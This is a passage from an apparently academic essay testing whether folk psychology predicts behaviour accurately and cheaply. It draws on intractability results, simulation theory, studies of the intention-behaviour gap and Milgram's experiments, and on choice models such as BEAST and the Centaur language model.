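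Zeppi and Blokpoel point out that settling for an approximation doesn't always make an intractable problem tractable, so the difficulty may remain even if people need only a rough answer. *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and colleagues, 2014) discusses another reply, that people never do the calculation and only behave as if they did. People surely don't do the calculation in their heads, but that doesn't remove the difficulty. If their answers matched the calculation in every case, the brain would have a fast solution to a problem that is thought to have none. If they match only in some cases, we still have to explain which cases those are and how people handle them so quickly.

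Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) tested one possible explanation in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* by asking 100 people to watch an agent stacking lettered blocks and guess which word it was spelling. Checking every word takes time in proportion to the number of words, and nine to eleven blocks can spell between 150 and 800 English words. In the proposed model, the letters already stacked bring a few words to mind, and the observer then drops any word that would make the agent's moves irrational. Someone who sees "ink" might think of "pink". If the agent then puts a T on top of the P, the observer drops "pink", because a person spelling it would not bury the letter they needed next.

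The version of the model that considered only two words at a time matched people's guesses best. It was about as accurate as the version that checked every word, and took a fraction of the computation. Its overlap with people's guesses was still only 0.36 at most, on a scale where 1 means identical guesses, compared with 0.31 for the version that checked every word. The shortcut also produced characteristic mistakes. When the first few moves suggested the wrong word, both the people and the model tended to stick with it for too long.

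This is good evidence that people avoid the intractable problem by considering very few candidates. In this task the candidates came from the players' knowledge of English, but someone guessing what a stranger wants needs another source of candidates.

### Using one's own mind as the model

On one view, that source is a theory made up of rules in people's heads, as in Stich and Ravenscroft's internal account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) calls this position "theory theory". It would require the brain to learn, store and apply the rules. In the 1980s Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman proposed an alternative called simulation, which would be less work for the brain because people would mostly use their own minds as a model of other people's.

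Morton's survey describes the three versions. In Heal's, a person who wants to predict what someone else will give as the product of 120 and 13 does the multiplication herself, and needs no theory of how people multiply. In Gordon's, a driver sees a deer run out in front of the car ahead and expects that car to brake and swerve, because that is what she would decide to do in its driver's place. Goldman points out that even someone who reasons from a theory has to attribute thousands of beliefs to the other person, and does so by assuming that other people believe roughly what she does.

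Gordon, in *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World*, compares simulation to video compression. Successive frames of a film are nearly identical, so a compressed file records only the changes between them. A predictor can likewise start from her own view of the world and adjust only where the other person's differs. If there is a puddle on the path, she expects a walker to step round it, and she doesn't have to represent the walker's belief about the puddle separately from her own. If the walker is staring at a phone, she makes one correction and expects the walker to step in the puddle.

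Simulation reduces what the predictor has to learn about minds, but it still takes computation. Her brain has to work through the other person's decision as well as her own. She doesn't notice the extra work because her brain is already equipped for it and does most of it unconsciously, but a fair comparison with the Martian's method should include it.

Simulation also narrows the goals a predictor has to consider, because it starts with only her own. That works only if the other person is similar to her. Morton imagines that the driver ahead hates deer more than he loves his car. To predict him correctly, the driver behind must replace her wish to avoid hitting a deer with a wish to hit one, which she can do only if she knows about his hatred. If she doesn't, and he speeds up, she has to search for an explanation, and simulation doesn't limit how long that search will take. Gordon accepts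 that simulating people from very different cultures might require extensive correction. He argues that this mattered little for most of human history, when people mainly met others who shared their surroundings and upbringing.

Gordon cites experiments by Diana Tamir and Jason Mitchell, who asked volunteers to judge the likely preferences of strangers, such as whether they would enjoy winter sports. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, was higher when the volunteers saw a stranger as less like themselves. This would be expected if people start from their own preferences and adjust, although activity in one region doesn't measure how much work the whole brain does. The maze experiments cannot settle whether people use a theory or simulation, because the equations would fit either, according to Baker and colleagues.

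### Roles, habits and reputations

Dennett wrote in 1981 that the intentional strategy was the only way of predicting behaviour that "we all know now". The philosophers José Luis Bermúdez and Kristin Andrews have argued that much of the time people use simpler methods.

Bermúdez's main examples are social roles and routines. A customer in a restaurant can predict that the waiter will bring a menu, take the order and later bring the bill. She has to recognise that he is a waiter, but she doesn't need to consider what he believes or wants. The psychologists Roger Schank and Robert Abelson called such sequences "scripts" in 1977. Bermúdez also mentions tit-for-tat, a strategy from game theory in which a player cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. Someone who uses this strategy with a neighbour only has to remember what the neighbour did last.

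In *The functions of folk psychology*, Andrews questions an assumption behind much of the philosophical debate, that a single cognitive mechanism produces both predictions and explanations. If the mechanisms are separate, people might explain an action by beliefs and desires without having used either to predict it. Andrews holds that people often predict from character traits, stereotypes and past behaviour. If a colleague has been late for nine of the last ten meetings, people can reasonably expect him to be late again, whether he is disorganised, overworked or late on purpose.

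These methods avoid the intractable problem because the predictor never infers a goal. Once she has learned the script or habit, she only needs to recognise that it applies, but learning it takes data. According to Baker and colleagues, computer models that predict behaviour from learned links between goals and actions need either someone to supply the links or a large set of observed actions from which to estimate them. A model that assumes rationality can predict behaviour in a new situation without either. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe used such a model to predict what an agent would do when its surroundings changed.

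If smoke pours out of the restaurant kitchen, the customer's knowledge of how meals usually go no longer helps her. She can still predict that the waiter will head for the exit, because he can see the smoke and wants to live. Another problem with stereotypes is that a false one is just as quick to apply as a true one.

All of these methods belong to folk psychology, but none of them predicts behaviour from beliefs and desires, which matters for the trade-off argument. If most everyday predictions take little effort because people rely on roles and habits, that is a reason to keep using roles and habits. But it is weak evidence of how much effort it takes to work out what someone believes and wants, which people may do mainly when the easier methods fail.

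### Coordinating without predicting

Morton (1996) goes further and argues that people often manage their dealings with one another without predicting anything. He opposes what he calls the prediction thesis, which says that when people decide what to do, the information they use about others consists largely of predictions that those others will perform specific actions. Morton agrees that people know a good deal about what others will do, and he doesn't claim to have refuted the thesis. He argues that the usual reason for believing it, that social life would be impossible otherwise, is a bad one.

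In one of his cases, Yolanthe and Bruno have arranged to meet at the train station, but a strike has disrupted the trains and Yolanthe has come into town by bus. She remembers that Bruno likes high places and that he knows she likes optical curiosities, so she goes to the camera obscura overlooking the gorge, though she won't be surprised if he isn't there. In another case, Xantippe has agreed by telephone to sell a rare stamp to Carlos, and each has promised to post their side of the bargain at once. She sends the stamp without knowing whether he will pay. She then asks other collectors about his reputation, so that she can try to get the stamp back if he turns out to be dishonest.

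Morton separates predictions from expectations. A person uses a prediction to make a decision, while an expectation is an opinion about others that the person forms in the course of deciding. Yolanthe looked for a place that would make sense to both her and Bruno and decided to go there, which gave her some reason to expect him. She didn't base her decision on a prediction of where he would go.

If she had tried to predict Bruno first, she might never have finished, because where he goes depends on where he thinks she will go. Morton illustrates this with two drivers, Rosemary and Basil, who want the same parking space. To predict whether Basil will rush for it, Rosemary has to work out what he expects her to do, which depends on what he thinks she expects him to do, and so on. People usually avoid this regress by considering only the outcomes that everyone involved would find natural.

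Morton sets out a procedure for doing so. Each person lists the standard outcomes, identifies which of their own actions could lead to one of them, drops any that would require the other person to act out of character, and chooses from the rest. Dropping those options requires some idea of what the other person will do, so a defender of the prediction thesis could say that the procedure still relies on prediction. Xantippe's enquiries about Carlos also look like an attempt to find out how likely he is to pay. Morton can answer that the thesis requires people to predict a specific action, and neither woman does. Whether or not this counts as prediction, ruling out a few options takes much less work than calculating what someone will do.

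If Morton is right, a successful meeting is weak evidence that people predict one another accurately. Yolanthe and Bruno find each other partly because both are looking for the same sort of place. More detailed data might not have helped Yolanthe much. A perfect scan of Bruno's brain that morning could not have shown her a decision he hadn't yet made. To calculate his decision from the scan, she would have had to include his thoughts about what she would do.

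### How much of the premise survives

The claim that people need very few new facts to predict behaviour holds up well, because they can rely on default assumptions, their own minds and familiar routines for the rest. They have to acquire the background knowledge anyway to live with others, so one more prediction takes almost no extra learning.

Everyday prediction takes little computing when the other person resembles the predictor, only a few goals are plausible, or a routine applies. A negotiator with several hidden aims, or a visitor from an unfamiliar culture, may meet none of these conditions. People then settle on one of the first explanations that come to mind, as the players did with the lettered blocks, rather than computing for centuries. Hard cases therefore take little extra effort, but people are more likely to get them wrong.

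The trade-off argument only needs folk psychology to require fewer resources than the alternatives, and the intractability result doesn't give the alternatives an advantage. A scientist who infers people's goals from their behaviour faces the same rapid growth in possibilities and must also limit which goals to consider. Predicting from the physical state of the brain avoids inferring goals but requires measuring the brain first.

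## How accurate everyday predictions are

The trade-off argument assumes that folk psychology predicts behaviour well at the level of detail people ordinarily want, since an easy prediction is of little use if it is usually wrong. Fodor (1987), in *The Persistence of the Attitudes*, defends a similar claim with an example. A stranger rings him in New York from Arizona and asks whether he would like to lecture there next Tuesday. Fodor says yes, and that he will be on the 3 p.m. flight. Several days later and several thousand miles away, he gets off the plane and the stranger is there to meet him.

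Everyday predictions can do more than assume that things will go on as usual. On an ordinary Tuesday, the chance of finding a particular New York philosopher at a particular airport in Arizona is close to zero, but it becomes very likely if he has agreed in a short phone call to be there. Fodor remarks that mechanics is no help in predicting where his body will be next Thursday, and that the best way to find out is to ask him.

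Fodor thinks people overlook how often everyday predictions of behaviour succeed because only the failures attract attention. In *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, Hermia wakes alone in the wood and reasons that Lysander can't have left willingly because he loves her, so his rival Demetrius has probably killed him. She is wrong, and her mistake is more dramatic than a routine success such as correctly predicting when a lecturer will arrive. Fodor admits that he cannot put a figure on the success rate, and offers only his impression that people "manage pretty well".

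Any figure for the accuracy of everyday predictions would depend on what counts as a failure. Fodor says that if an expected visitor doesn't turn up at the airport, the airline is more likely to be at fault than folk psychology. He compares the theory's generalisations to the geological one that a meandering river erodes its outside bank, which geologists don't give up just because a river sometimes freezes or somebody builds a dam. This is a fair defence of the theory, but the premise is about whether predictions come true, so a prediction that fails because of a cancelled flight has to count as an error.

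### Whether beliefs and desires do the work

In *Is folk psychology predictive?*, a contributor to the PhilPapers philosophy forum agrees that people often predict one another successfully, but sees no evidence that they need to attribute beliefs and desires to do it. On this view, we can expect pedestrians to look both ways because people generally do, a good chess player to take an undefended rook because she has the skill, and a visitor to come at ten because he agreed to. The contributor knows of no experiment that tries to show that such attributions are indispensable, and asks for a single real-life case where they are.

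Fodor's airport story doesn't meet this challenge, because the host could have relied on the rule that people usually do what they say they will. Fodor replies that the rule is itself psychological. He says that no acoustic property is shared by every utterance of a given word and by nothing else, and that many different movements can count as meeting someone at an airport, so nobody can state the rule in terms of sounds and movements. He adds that this is why nobody could build a typewriter that takes dictation, but software now does so routinely without working out what the speaker wants. His reply shows only that the host had to understand speech and recognise actions, which the host may have done without considering Fodor's beliefs.

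Better evidence would come from cases in which a person's habits and beliefs lead to different predictions. Suppose a colleague takes the 8.10 train every day, but this morning somebody has wrongly told her that it isn't running. Someone going by her habit or the real timetable would expect her to catch the train, while someone going by her belief would expect her to take the bus. An experimenter could test whether people who know what she has heard predict her behaviour better than people who don't. A sceptic could still explain their success with a new rule, that people who hear of a cancelled train take the bus, but would need more rules for closed roads and empty shops. Belief-desire prediction covers all these cases in advance with one principle. That makes it plausible that people use it in unfamiliar cases, but doesn't show how often they are right.

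People also combine the two methods. Even on the standard view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they need generalisations about what others typically do as well as principles about beliefs and desires. Some philosophers think prediction isn't the main purpose of ascribing beliefs. Uwe Peters describes Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki's view that folk psychology mainly shapes people, for instance through social norms, to make them easier to coordinate with. On that view, Fodor turns up partly because people in his society blame those who break their word. This doesn't make his host's prediction less accurate, but it may not hold where nobody enforces the norm.

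Folk psychology's predictions could still be accurate despite all this, because folk psychology includes habits, rules and norms. There is much less direct evidence for the narrower claim that predictions based on beliefs and desires are accurate.

### How often people do what they intend

Psychologists have tested something close to Fodor's advice to ask him. They ask people what they intend to do, then record what they do. *Intention Behaviour Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) describes a 2002 review in which Sheeran combined ten meta-analyses covering 422 studies. The average correlation between intention and later behaviour was 0.53, which means that intention accounted for 28% of the variation in behaviour (0.53 squared; McDermott, 2016). In other reviews the figure is 18 to 23%, with studies of physical activity near the bottom of that range.

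Explaining 28% of the variance in behaviour amounts to a fairly good hit rate. If half the participants in a study say they will do something, and half of all participants do it, a correlation of 0.53 means that 76.5% act as they said, compared with the 50% that tossing a coin would predict correctly.

The correlation doesn't show that intentions produce the behaviour, because people who already run every week will both intend to run and go running. Webb and Sheeran's *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) therefore collected 47 experiments in which researchers strengthened the intentions of a randomly chosen group and compared its later behaviour with a control group's. Medium-to-large changes in intention led to only small-to-medium changes in behaviour. By psychologists' usual convention, a small effect is a fifth of a standard deviation, a medium one is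 half and a large one is four-fifths. McDermott reports that some techniques strengthened people's intentions without affecting what they did.

People's intentions partly determine what they do, but much of their behaviour has other causes. Sheeran and Webb state that most behaviour is habitual or an automatic response to something in the situation. A more recent meta-analysis, Hagger and colleagues' *Effects of Habit and Intention on Behavior* (2023), examines both habit and intention as predictors.

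The visit to Arizona is probably more likely to happen than these averages suggest, because Fodor has committed himself to a time and place, and someone will be there to notice if he doesn't arrive. A person who intends to exercise more, by contrast, can put it off every day without anyone noticing.

### Forecasts of good behaviour

Asking people what they will do is a poor way to predict their behaviour when one answer makes them look good. In *Feeling "holier than thou"* (2000), Epley and Dunning investigated why people expect to behave more generously than their peers. *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) summarises several of the results. One test used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray.

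| What students could do | Said they would | Forecast for other students | Did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Vote in a presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |

The students' forecasts about themselves were too high by 23 to 40 percentage points. Since 83% said they would buy a daffodil and only 43% did, at most 60% can have predicted their own behaviour correctly. Someone who knew nothing about them and predicted that none of them would buy one would have been right 57% of the time.

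Students' forecasts about other students missed the three actual rates by only 3 to 13 points, or just over 7 on average, and Dunning concludes that people have a rough but valid understanding of human nature. This accuracy is less impressive when compared with always guessing 50%, which would have missed the same rates by 7, 11 and 11 points, or nearly 10 on average.

The gap between predictions about oneself and about others also appeared with money. *Americans aren't as nice as they think they are* (Cornell University News Service, 2001) describes a study in which students expected to give away about half of a $5 fee and thought that others would give about $1.80. The average gift was $1.53. The gifts totalled $19.89, which implies that only 13 students faced the real choice, so the exact amounts don't deserve much weight.

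People can be better at predicting how much a situation changes behaviour than how common the behaviour is. Dunning and a colleague asked students to imagine a research assistant spilling a box of jigsaw pieces and to predict how many people would help. The students thought that 72% of others would help if alone and 50% if in a group of three. The actual figures were 50% and 23%. Both predictions were more than 20 points too high, but the predicted drop of 22 points was close to the actual drop of 27. The students expected the group to have little or no effect on their own behaviour, putting their chance of helping at roughly 90% in both cases.

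These forecasts are about how many people will do something, and someone can get that right without knowing which people will do it. People predicted who would vote about as well for others as for themselves. Forecasts by peers who had five pieces of information about a person's view of an election correlated at 0.48 with whether that person voted, compared with 0.51 for people's forecasts about themselves. This supports the claim that everyday prediction needs little data, since the peers knew much less about the person than the person did.

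### Particular people and particular occasions

In 1990 Dunning and colleagues asked college students to predict how another student would react in various situations and to say how confident they were. Some made predictions about a student they had just met and interviewed, and others about their roommate. The researchers compared the predictions with the other students' own responses and found that both groups were overconfident. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* puts the overconfidence at roughly 10 to 15% in this and related work, which covered more than 10,000 predictions people made about themselves and others.

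Overconfidence undermines part of the case for predicting with little effort. Dennett's bettor could profit from a crude rule because he allowed for its errors when choosing the odds. Someone who is 75% sure of a prediction would expect to break even on a bet that pays one unit if he is right and costs three if he is wrong. If he is right only 65% of the time, he loses an average of 0.4 units per bet.

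Knowing someone longer doesn't reliably make predictions about them more accurate. Swann and Gill (1997), in *Confidence and Accuracy in Person Perception*, studied dating partners and college roommates. The longer a couple had been together, the more confident they tended to be about matters such as each other's sexual history and favourite activities, but they were not consistently more accurate. Familiarity does help with some questions. Dunning cites a study in which roommates and parents predicted more accurately than the student how long the student's romance would last.

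People may feel that they know a friend well because they do know what the friend is like on average. Suppose that a trait such as punctuality has a correlation of 0.3 with whether someone is on time on any one occasion. Traffic, mood and missed buses also matter, but they vary from day to day and largely cancel out over many occasions, while the trait stays the same. If the trait is the only thing that the occasions have in common, its correlation with the average of *n* occasions is

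*r*ₙ = *r*√*n* / √(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*²)

When *r* is 0.3, this gives a correlation of 0.58 for five occasions and 0.81 for twenty. Someone could therefore be right that a colleague is generally punctual, and have good evidence for it, yet do only a little better than chance when predicting whether she will be on time this Thursday. If she is equally likely to be late or on time, a correlation of 0.3 means the prediction is right 65% of the time.

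### Obedience in Milgram's experiment

A famous failure of everyday prediction concerns an experiment at Yale, reported in *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963). Milgram told 40 men that they were helping to study learning. Each had to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch at a time from 15 volts to 450. The other man was an accomplice and the shocks were fake. At 300 volts the accomplice pounded on the wall and then stopped answering. If a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on, up to four times.

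Milgram described his obedience experiment, in which participants were told to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, in detail to 14 final-year psychology students. He asked them to predict how 100 Americans of various ages and occupations would behave. The students estimated that between 0 and 3% would continue to the maximum of 450 volts, with an average estimate of 1.2%. In the experiment, 26 of the 40 men (65%) did so, and nobody stopped before 300 volts. A forecaster who predicted that each man would refuse at some point would have been right 35% of the time, compared with an expected 50% for a coin toss.

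Fourteen students are a small sample, but experts did no better. Milgram reports in *The Perils of Obedience* that psychiatrists expected most people to stop by 150 volts and only one in a thousand to give the highest shock. In the version he describes, the victim protested aloud and demanded to be let out, but 25 of 40 people still gave the highest shock.

In another version of the experiment, Milgram let 40 people choose the level of each shock themselves. The average shock was under 60 volts, and 38 of the 40 never went above 150. This is close to what the psychiatrists had expected of people under orders. They seem to have judged correctly what people want to do to a stranger, but badly underestimated the effect of an experimenter telling them to continue.

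Learning the result did not always correct the mistake. About 60% of the Yale undergraduates in Milgram's pilot study obeyed fully. A colleague assured him that ordinary people would behave quite differently, because Yale students were so aggressive and competitive, but the ordinary people Milgram went on to test behaved in the same way.

### Why the evidence seems to conflict

Fodor and the psychologists are sampling different situations. A researcher who wants to know what makes people vote needs some people who vote and some who don't. If everyone stops at a red light, there is no variation to correlate with anything. Milgram's experiment became famous because the result was so unexpected. But everyday life consists largely of situations where almost anyone would do the same thing. Dennett, replying to a critic who cited Proust's novels, agreed that unpredictability makes people interesting,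 but said it does so only against a background of routine predictability.

Measured accuracy depends heavily on the choice of cases. Suppose, using invented figures, that a person predicts correctly 99% of the time in routine cases and 60% of the time in open ones, where people differ.

| Share of routine cases | Overall hit rate |
|---|---|
| 95% | 97% |
| 50% | 79.5% |
| None | 60% |

The predictor is equally skilled in each row. Even if 95% of cases are routine, about two-thirds of the errors come from the 5% that are open.

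A high hit rate may also owe very little to knowledge of the individual. If a share *p* of people do something, and a predictor says "yes" equally often, with a correlation of *r* between predictions and acts, then

hit rate = 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)

The next table uses the correlation of 0.53 from the studies of intentions, and compares the result with always predicting what most people do.

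| Share of people who do it | Always predicting "yes" | Predicting with *r* = 0.53 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 76.5% | 26.5 |
| 70% | 70% | 80.3% | 10.3 |
| 90% | 90% | 91.5% | 1.5 |
| 99% | 99% | 99.1% | 0.1 |

When 90% of people do something, predicting that everyone will do it is right 90% of the time, and asking each person about their intentions raises accuracy only to 91.5%. Because of this base-rate problem, Dennett's claim that everyday predictions work "almost all the time" could be true even if beliefs and desires contribute almost nothing to most of them.

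Knowing the base rate is itself knowledge of people. Dennett's Martian lacks it, and Milgram's forecasters got it badly wrong. The right base rate can also depend on what someone has said. Few people are at an Arizona airport at any given moment, but most people who have promised to be there will come, so the host has to understand the promise to know which rate applies.

### Where the premise holds

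Everyday predictions are most likely to be accurate when they are coarse and concern familiar situations in which nearly everyone behaves alike. They are probably also accurate when people have made a definite arrangement and someone else will notice if they don't keep it. The evidence for both claims is mostly common experience. Researchers could test them directly by prompting people at random moments to write down what they expect someone to do next, then checking what happens. This would sample ordinary predictions instead of puzzling ones.

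Everyday predictions of open choices, such as whether an acquaintance will vote, are only moderately accurate. They correlate with actual behaviour at about 0.5, which means being right roughly three times in four when both outcomes are equally likely. That is useful, but people tend to trust such predictions too much. People predict their own generosity poorly, and predictions can fail completely when an unfamiliar situation puts strong pressure on people, as Milgram's obedience experiments did.

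Whether this is good enough depends partly on what "ordinarily" means. If each prediction counts once, routine predictions dominate and the premise seems secure. But people also have to decide whom to hire, whom to marry and whether a friend will repay a loan. These questions are rare and have uncertain answers, and a mistake can have very serious consequences.

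## What models from cognitive science add

The third premise of the trade-off argument is that finer methods make fewer errors or answer finer questions than folk psychology, but require far more resources. Some of these methods need no information about the brain. For example, a cognitive scientist can fit a model to people's recorded choices and use it to predict other choices. The clearest evidence of what this adds comes from choices between gambles, because researchers have tested dozens of models on the same gambles.

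### How to build a model of choice

Suppose someone can choose between $45 for certain and a gamble with a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. The simplest theory is that people choose the option with the higher expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. The gamble's expected value is $50, so this theory predicts that everyone will take it.

Expected utility theory replaces each payoff *x* with its utility *u*(*x*), the value that the person places on it:

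value of a gamble = Σ *p* × *u*(*x*)

If the utility of a sum of money is its square root, the gamble is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 and the certain $45 is worth 6.7. The formula used earlier for inverse planning turns these values into choice probabilities. With β at 1, it predicts that about 85% of people will take the $45. This is a mathematical version of belief-desire prediction. The gamble's probabilities represent what people believe, and the utilities represent what they want.

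Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, also replaces each probability *p* with a weight π(*p*), because people often give unlikely outcomes too much weight. If someone treats a 1% chance as if it were 5%, and takes money at face value, a 1% chance of $1,000 is worth $50 to them. They will prefer it to a certain $20, although its expected value is $10. The theory also assumes that people care more about a loss than about a gain of the same size, which psychologists call loss aversion.

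After choosing one of these forms, the researcher adjusts the utilities, weights and β until the model's predictions match people's past choices as closely as possible. The researcher then tests the model on gambles or people left out of the fitting, because a flexible model may have overfitted the sample.

### What ten thousand gambling problems added

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected people's choices on 9,831 problems, each offering two gambles. The largest earlier dataset had fewer than 300 problems. They trained neural networks, which are flexible models that learn from examples, on about 9,000 of the problems and tested them on the rest. Some of the networks had to follow an existing theory. The expected-utility network, for example, could learn any utility curve but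 had to multiply utilities by probabilities and add up the results. The least restricted network could combine the facts about the two gambles in any way.

In *A Random Rule Model*, Seror (2026) later retrained the same kinds of model on this dataset and measured how far their predictions were from the share of people who chose each gamble. The table combines the two sets of results. The "typical miss" is the square root of the average squared error.

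| Model | Picked the gamble most people chose | Typical miss in the share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 81.4% | 14.9 percentage points |
| Prospect theory | 82.3% | 14.4 |
| Unrestricted network | 84.8% | 11.6 |
| Mixture of theories | 84.2% | 10.7 |

Tossing a coin would pick the more popular gamble half the time. Expected utility picks it 81.4% of the time, and the unrestricted network adds only 3.4 points. The network has a larger advantage in predicting what share of people will choose each gamble, where its average squared error is 39% lower than expected utility's. A model that predicts 60% when 85% of people prefer a gamble has the right favourite but misses the share by 25 points. The extra data therefore help most when someone needs to know the share, as an insurer might, and much less when they only need to know which option is more popular.

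Predictions improved most when the network's valuation of one gamble could depend on what the other gamble offered. *To predict human choice, consider the context* (2021) identifies the assumption that people value each option separately as the main weakness of popular theories. Peterson and colleagues built the mixture of theories to represent this dependence in a way people can understand. The model has two utility curves, only one of which shows loss aversion, and two ways of weighting probabilities. It blends them differently depending on the pair of gambles.

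The comparison is a limited test of folk psychology because expected utility only stands in for what an ordinary person would predict. Someone asked to guess which gamble most people would choose might do better or worse than 81.4%.

### Theory is worth more when data are few

The networks' advantage depended on having a large dataset. Peterson and colleagues found that theories devised by people tended to predict better than the networks when both had only as much data as earlier studies had collected.

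*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition at that smaller scale. Entrants used data on 210 problems to predict choices on 60 more, which the organisers kept secret until the deadline. Twenty teams submitted models. The only model that used no behavioural theory came 16th. The runner-up used no machine learning, and its predictions were not significantly worse than the winner's.

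The organisers measured each model's accuracy by how many people's choices a researcher would have to observe before the average of those choices predicted the next person's choice better than the model did. The winner scored 23.7, the runner-up 22.7 and the theory-free model 15.2. A researcher who uses the winning model on a new problem of this kind can therefore avoid observing about two dozen people.

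Both leading models relied on a theory called BEAST, short for "best estimate and sampling tools". *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) describes BEAST as starting with an estimate of each option's expected value, then adding the average of a few outcomes the person imagines, plus some random noise. The imagined outcomes may be a fair sample of the possibilities, or the person may treat all outcomes as equally likely, focus on the worst one, or consider only whether they would win or lose.

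On 48 of the competition's problems, BEAST's predictions were typically off by 10 percentage points, compared with 14 for the best version of prospect theory, though BEAST had somewhat more data to learn from. Another version of prospect theory, which predicted that everyone would choose the same option, was off by 37 points. Allowing for people's differences and inconsistency therefore improved accuracy far more than replacing prospect theory with BEAST. The ranking of the two theories is unsettled, as Agassi and Plonsky note that a version of prospect theory came first in a large comparison in 2022.

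Researchers can also use a theory to make up for a shortage of data. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) describes a neural network that first learns to copy BEAST's predictions on a large number of invented problems, then learns from the few real choices available. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, tested such a network on a laboratory dataset of 150 problems. It overfitted badly without the invented problems, but with them its typical error on unseen problems was 7.3 points, compared with 9.9 for BEAST itself. Lake (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, recommends the same two steps with Bayesian models of the mind in place of BEAST.

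Theory still helps when data are plentiful. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, tested the competition's winning model, BEAST-GB, on two large datasets. The model uses BEAST's prediction and the psychological ideas behind it as inputs to a standard machine-learning method. It predicted more accurately than neural networks trained on extensive data and than dozens of behavioural models.

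### New people and new problems

A model is most useful when it works outside the study that produced it. Thomas and colleagues tested the network that missed by 7.3 points on laboratory choices on Peterson's online dataset, where it missed by 16.6. A network trained on the online data missed by 11.4 points there and by 13.9 in the laboratory. The online participants chose more evenly between the two options even when one gamble was plainly better, so Thomas and colleagues suspected that some were guessing. When they added guessing and other noise to the laboratory network, its typical miss online fell to 12.4 points. Networks trained on the online data had partly learned how people behave when they pay little attention to the task.

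Seror trained several models on the online data and then tested them without adjustment on 180 problems from the competition. One was Seror's own model, which combines twelve simple rules, such as choosing the gamble whose worst outcome is better.

| Model | Typical miss, same dataset | Typical miss, second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 14.9 points | 17.8 points |
| Unrestricted network | 11.6 | 13.2 |
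| Twelve simple rules | 10.8 | 12.2 |
| Mixture of theories | 10.7 | 30.7 |

The mixture of theories went from most accurate to least accurate, which no one could have predicted from its score on the first dataset. Flexibility alone can't explain the failure, because the unrestricted network still predicted better than expected utility.

Seror also scored the models on 354,400 individual choices in the second dataset. The twelve-rule model typically gave a probability of 57% to the option the person chose, compared with 54% for expected utility and 50% for a coin toss. These models can predict fairly well how a crowd will divide between two gambles, but they use no information about the particular person choosing.

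*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) investigated what makes a model fail on new data, using models that predict the certain sum of money a person would consider as good as a given gamble. When the researchers trained and tested models on the same group of people, flexible machine-learning methods slightly outperformed economic theories for most groups, but the economic theories did better on new groups. The researchers divided each model's error by the lowest error that any of their methods could achieve on the new group. Between the 5th and 95th percentiles, this ratio ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory, one of the economic theories, and from 1.02 to 6.42 for a machine-learning method called a random forest.

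The difference almost disappeared when all the groups had faced the same gambles, so the flexible methods could predict the choices of new people but were less accurate on new gambles. This may be why Seror's unrestricted network stayed accurate, since it was trained on nearly 10,000 varied problems, which probably included some similar to most of those in the second dataset. If so, the range of situations in the training data matters more than the number of choices.

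### Centaur

Centaur is a single model intended to cover much more of human behaviour. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), published in Nature, presents it as able to predict behaviour in many kinds of experiment, including ones it was not trained on. The figures below come from the 2024 preprint, *Centaur*, by Binz, Akata and colleagues.

The team started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta had trained on a large amount of text. They trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychological experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. The team wrote out every experiment in ordinary English so that one model could learn from memory tests, gambles and games. The extra training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

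Centaur takes a description of an experiment and what a participant has done so far, then assigns a probability to each possible next response. The team tested it on the 10% of participants they had left out of training. Centaur typically gave a probability of 64% to the response the person actually made, while specialised cognitive models gave 57%. It predicted better than the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the team compared them.

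Llama scored 56% without any of the extra training. General knowledge of how people write and behave, together with a participant's earlier choices, was nearly enough to match the specialised models that scientists had designed for each task. Llama's training data may also have included published accounts of some of the experiments, so it might do less well on new ones.

Binz and colleagues also tried three changes that Centaur had not met in training:

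- In one experiment, a familiar task about spaceships became a story about magic carpets. Centaur gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 60%, compared with 54% for a specialised model.
- Another task had three options where the closest tasks in the training data had two. Centaur scored 66% and the specialised model 38%, barely better than the 33% that a random guess would earn.
- The third was a test of logical reasoning, a subject the team had kept out of the training data. Centaur scored 19% and Llama 15%.

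Critics accept much of this. *Centaur: A model without a theory* grants that Centaur predicts responses better than existing models in 159 of 160 experiments, and calls Psych-101 a valuable resource. It objects mainly to treating accurate prediction as progress towards a theory of the mind, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) shares this objection. A later section discusses that question.

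According to Science (2025), critics also pointed out that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can and respond at superhuman speed. A good model of people should make the same mistakes they do, so Centaur would predict their behaviour wrongly in those tasks.

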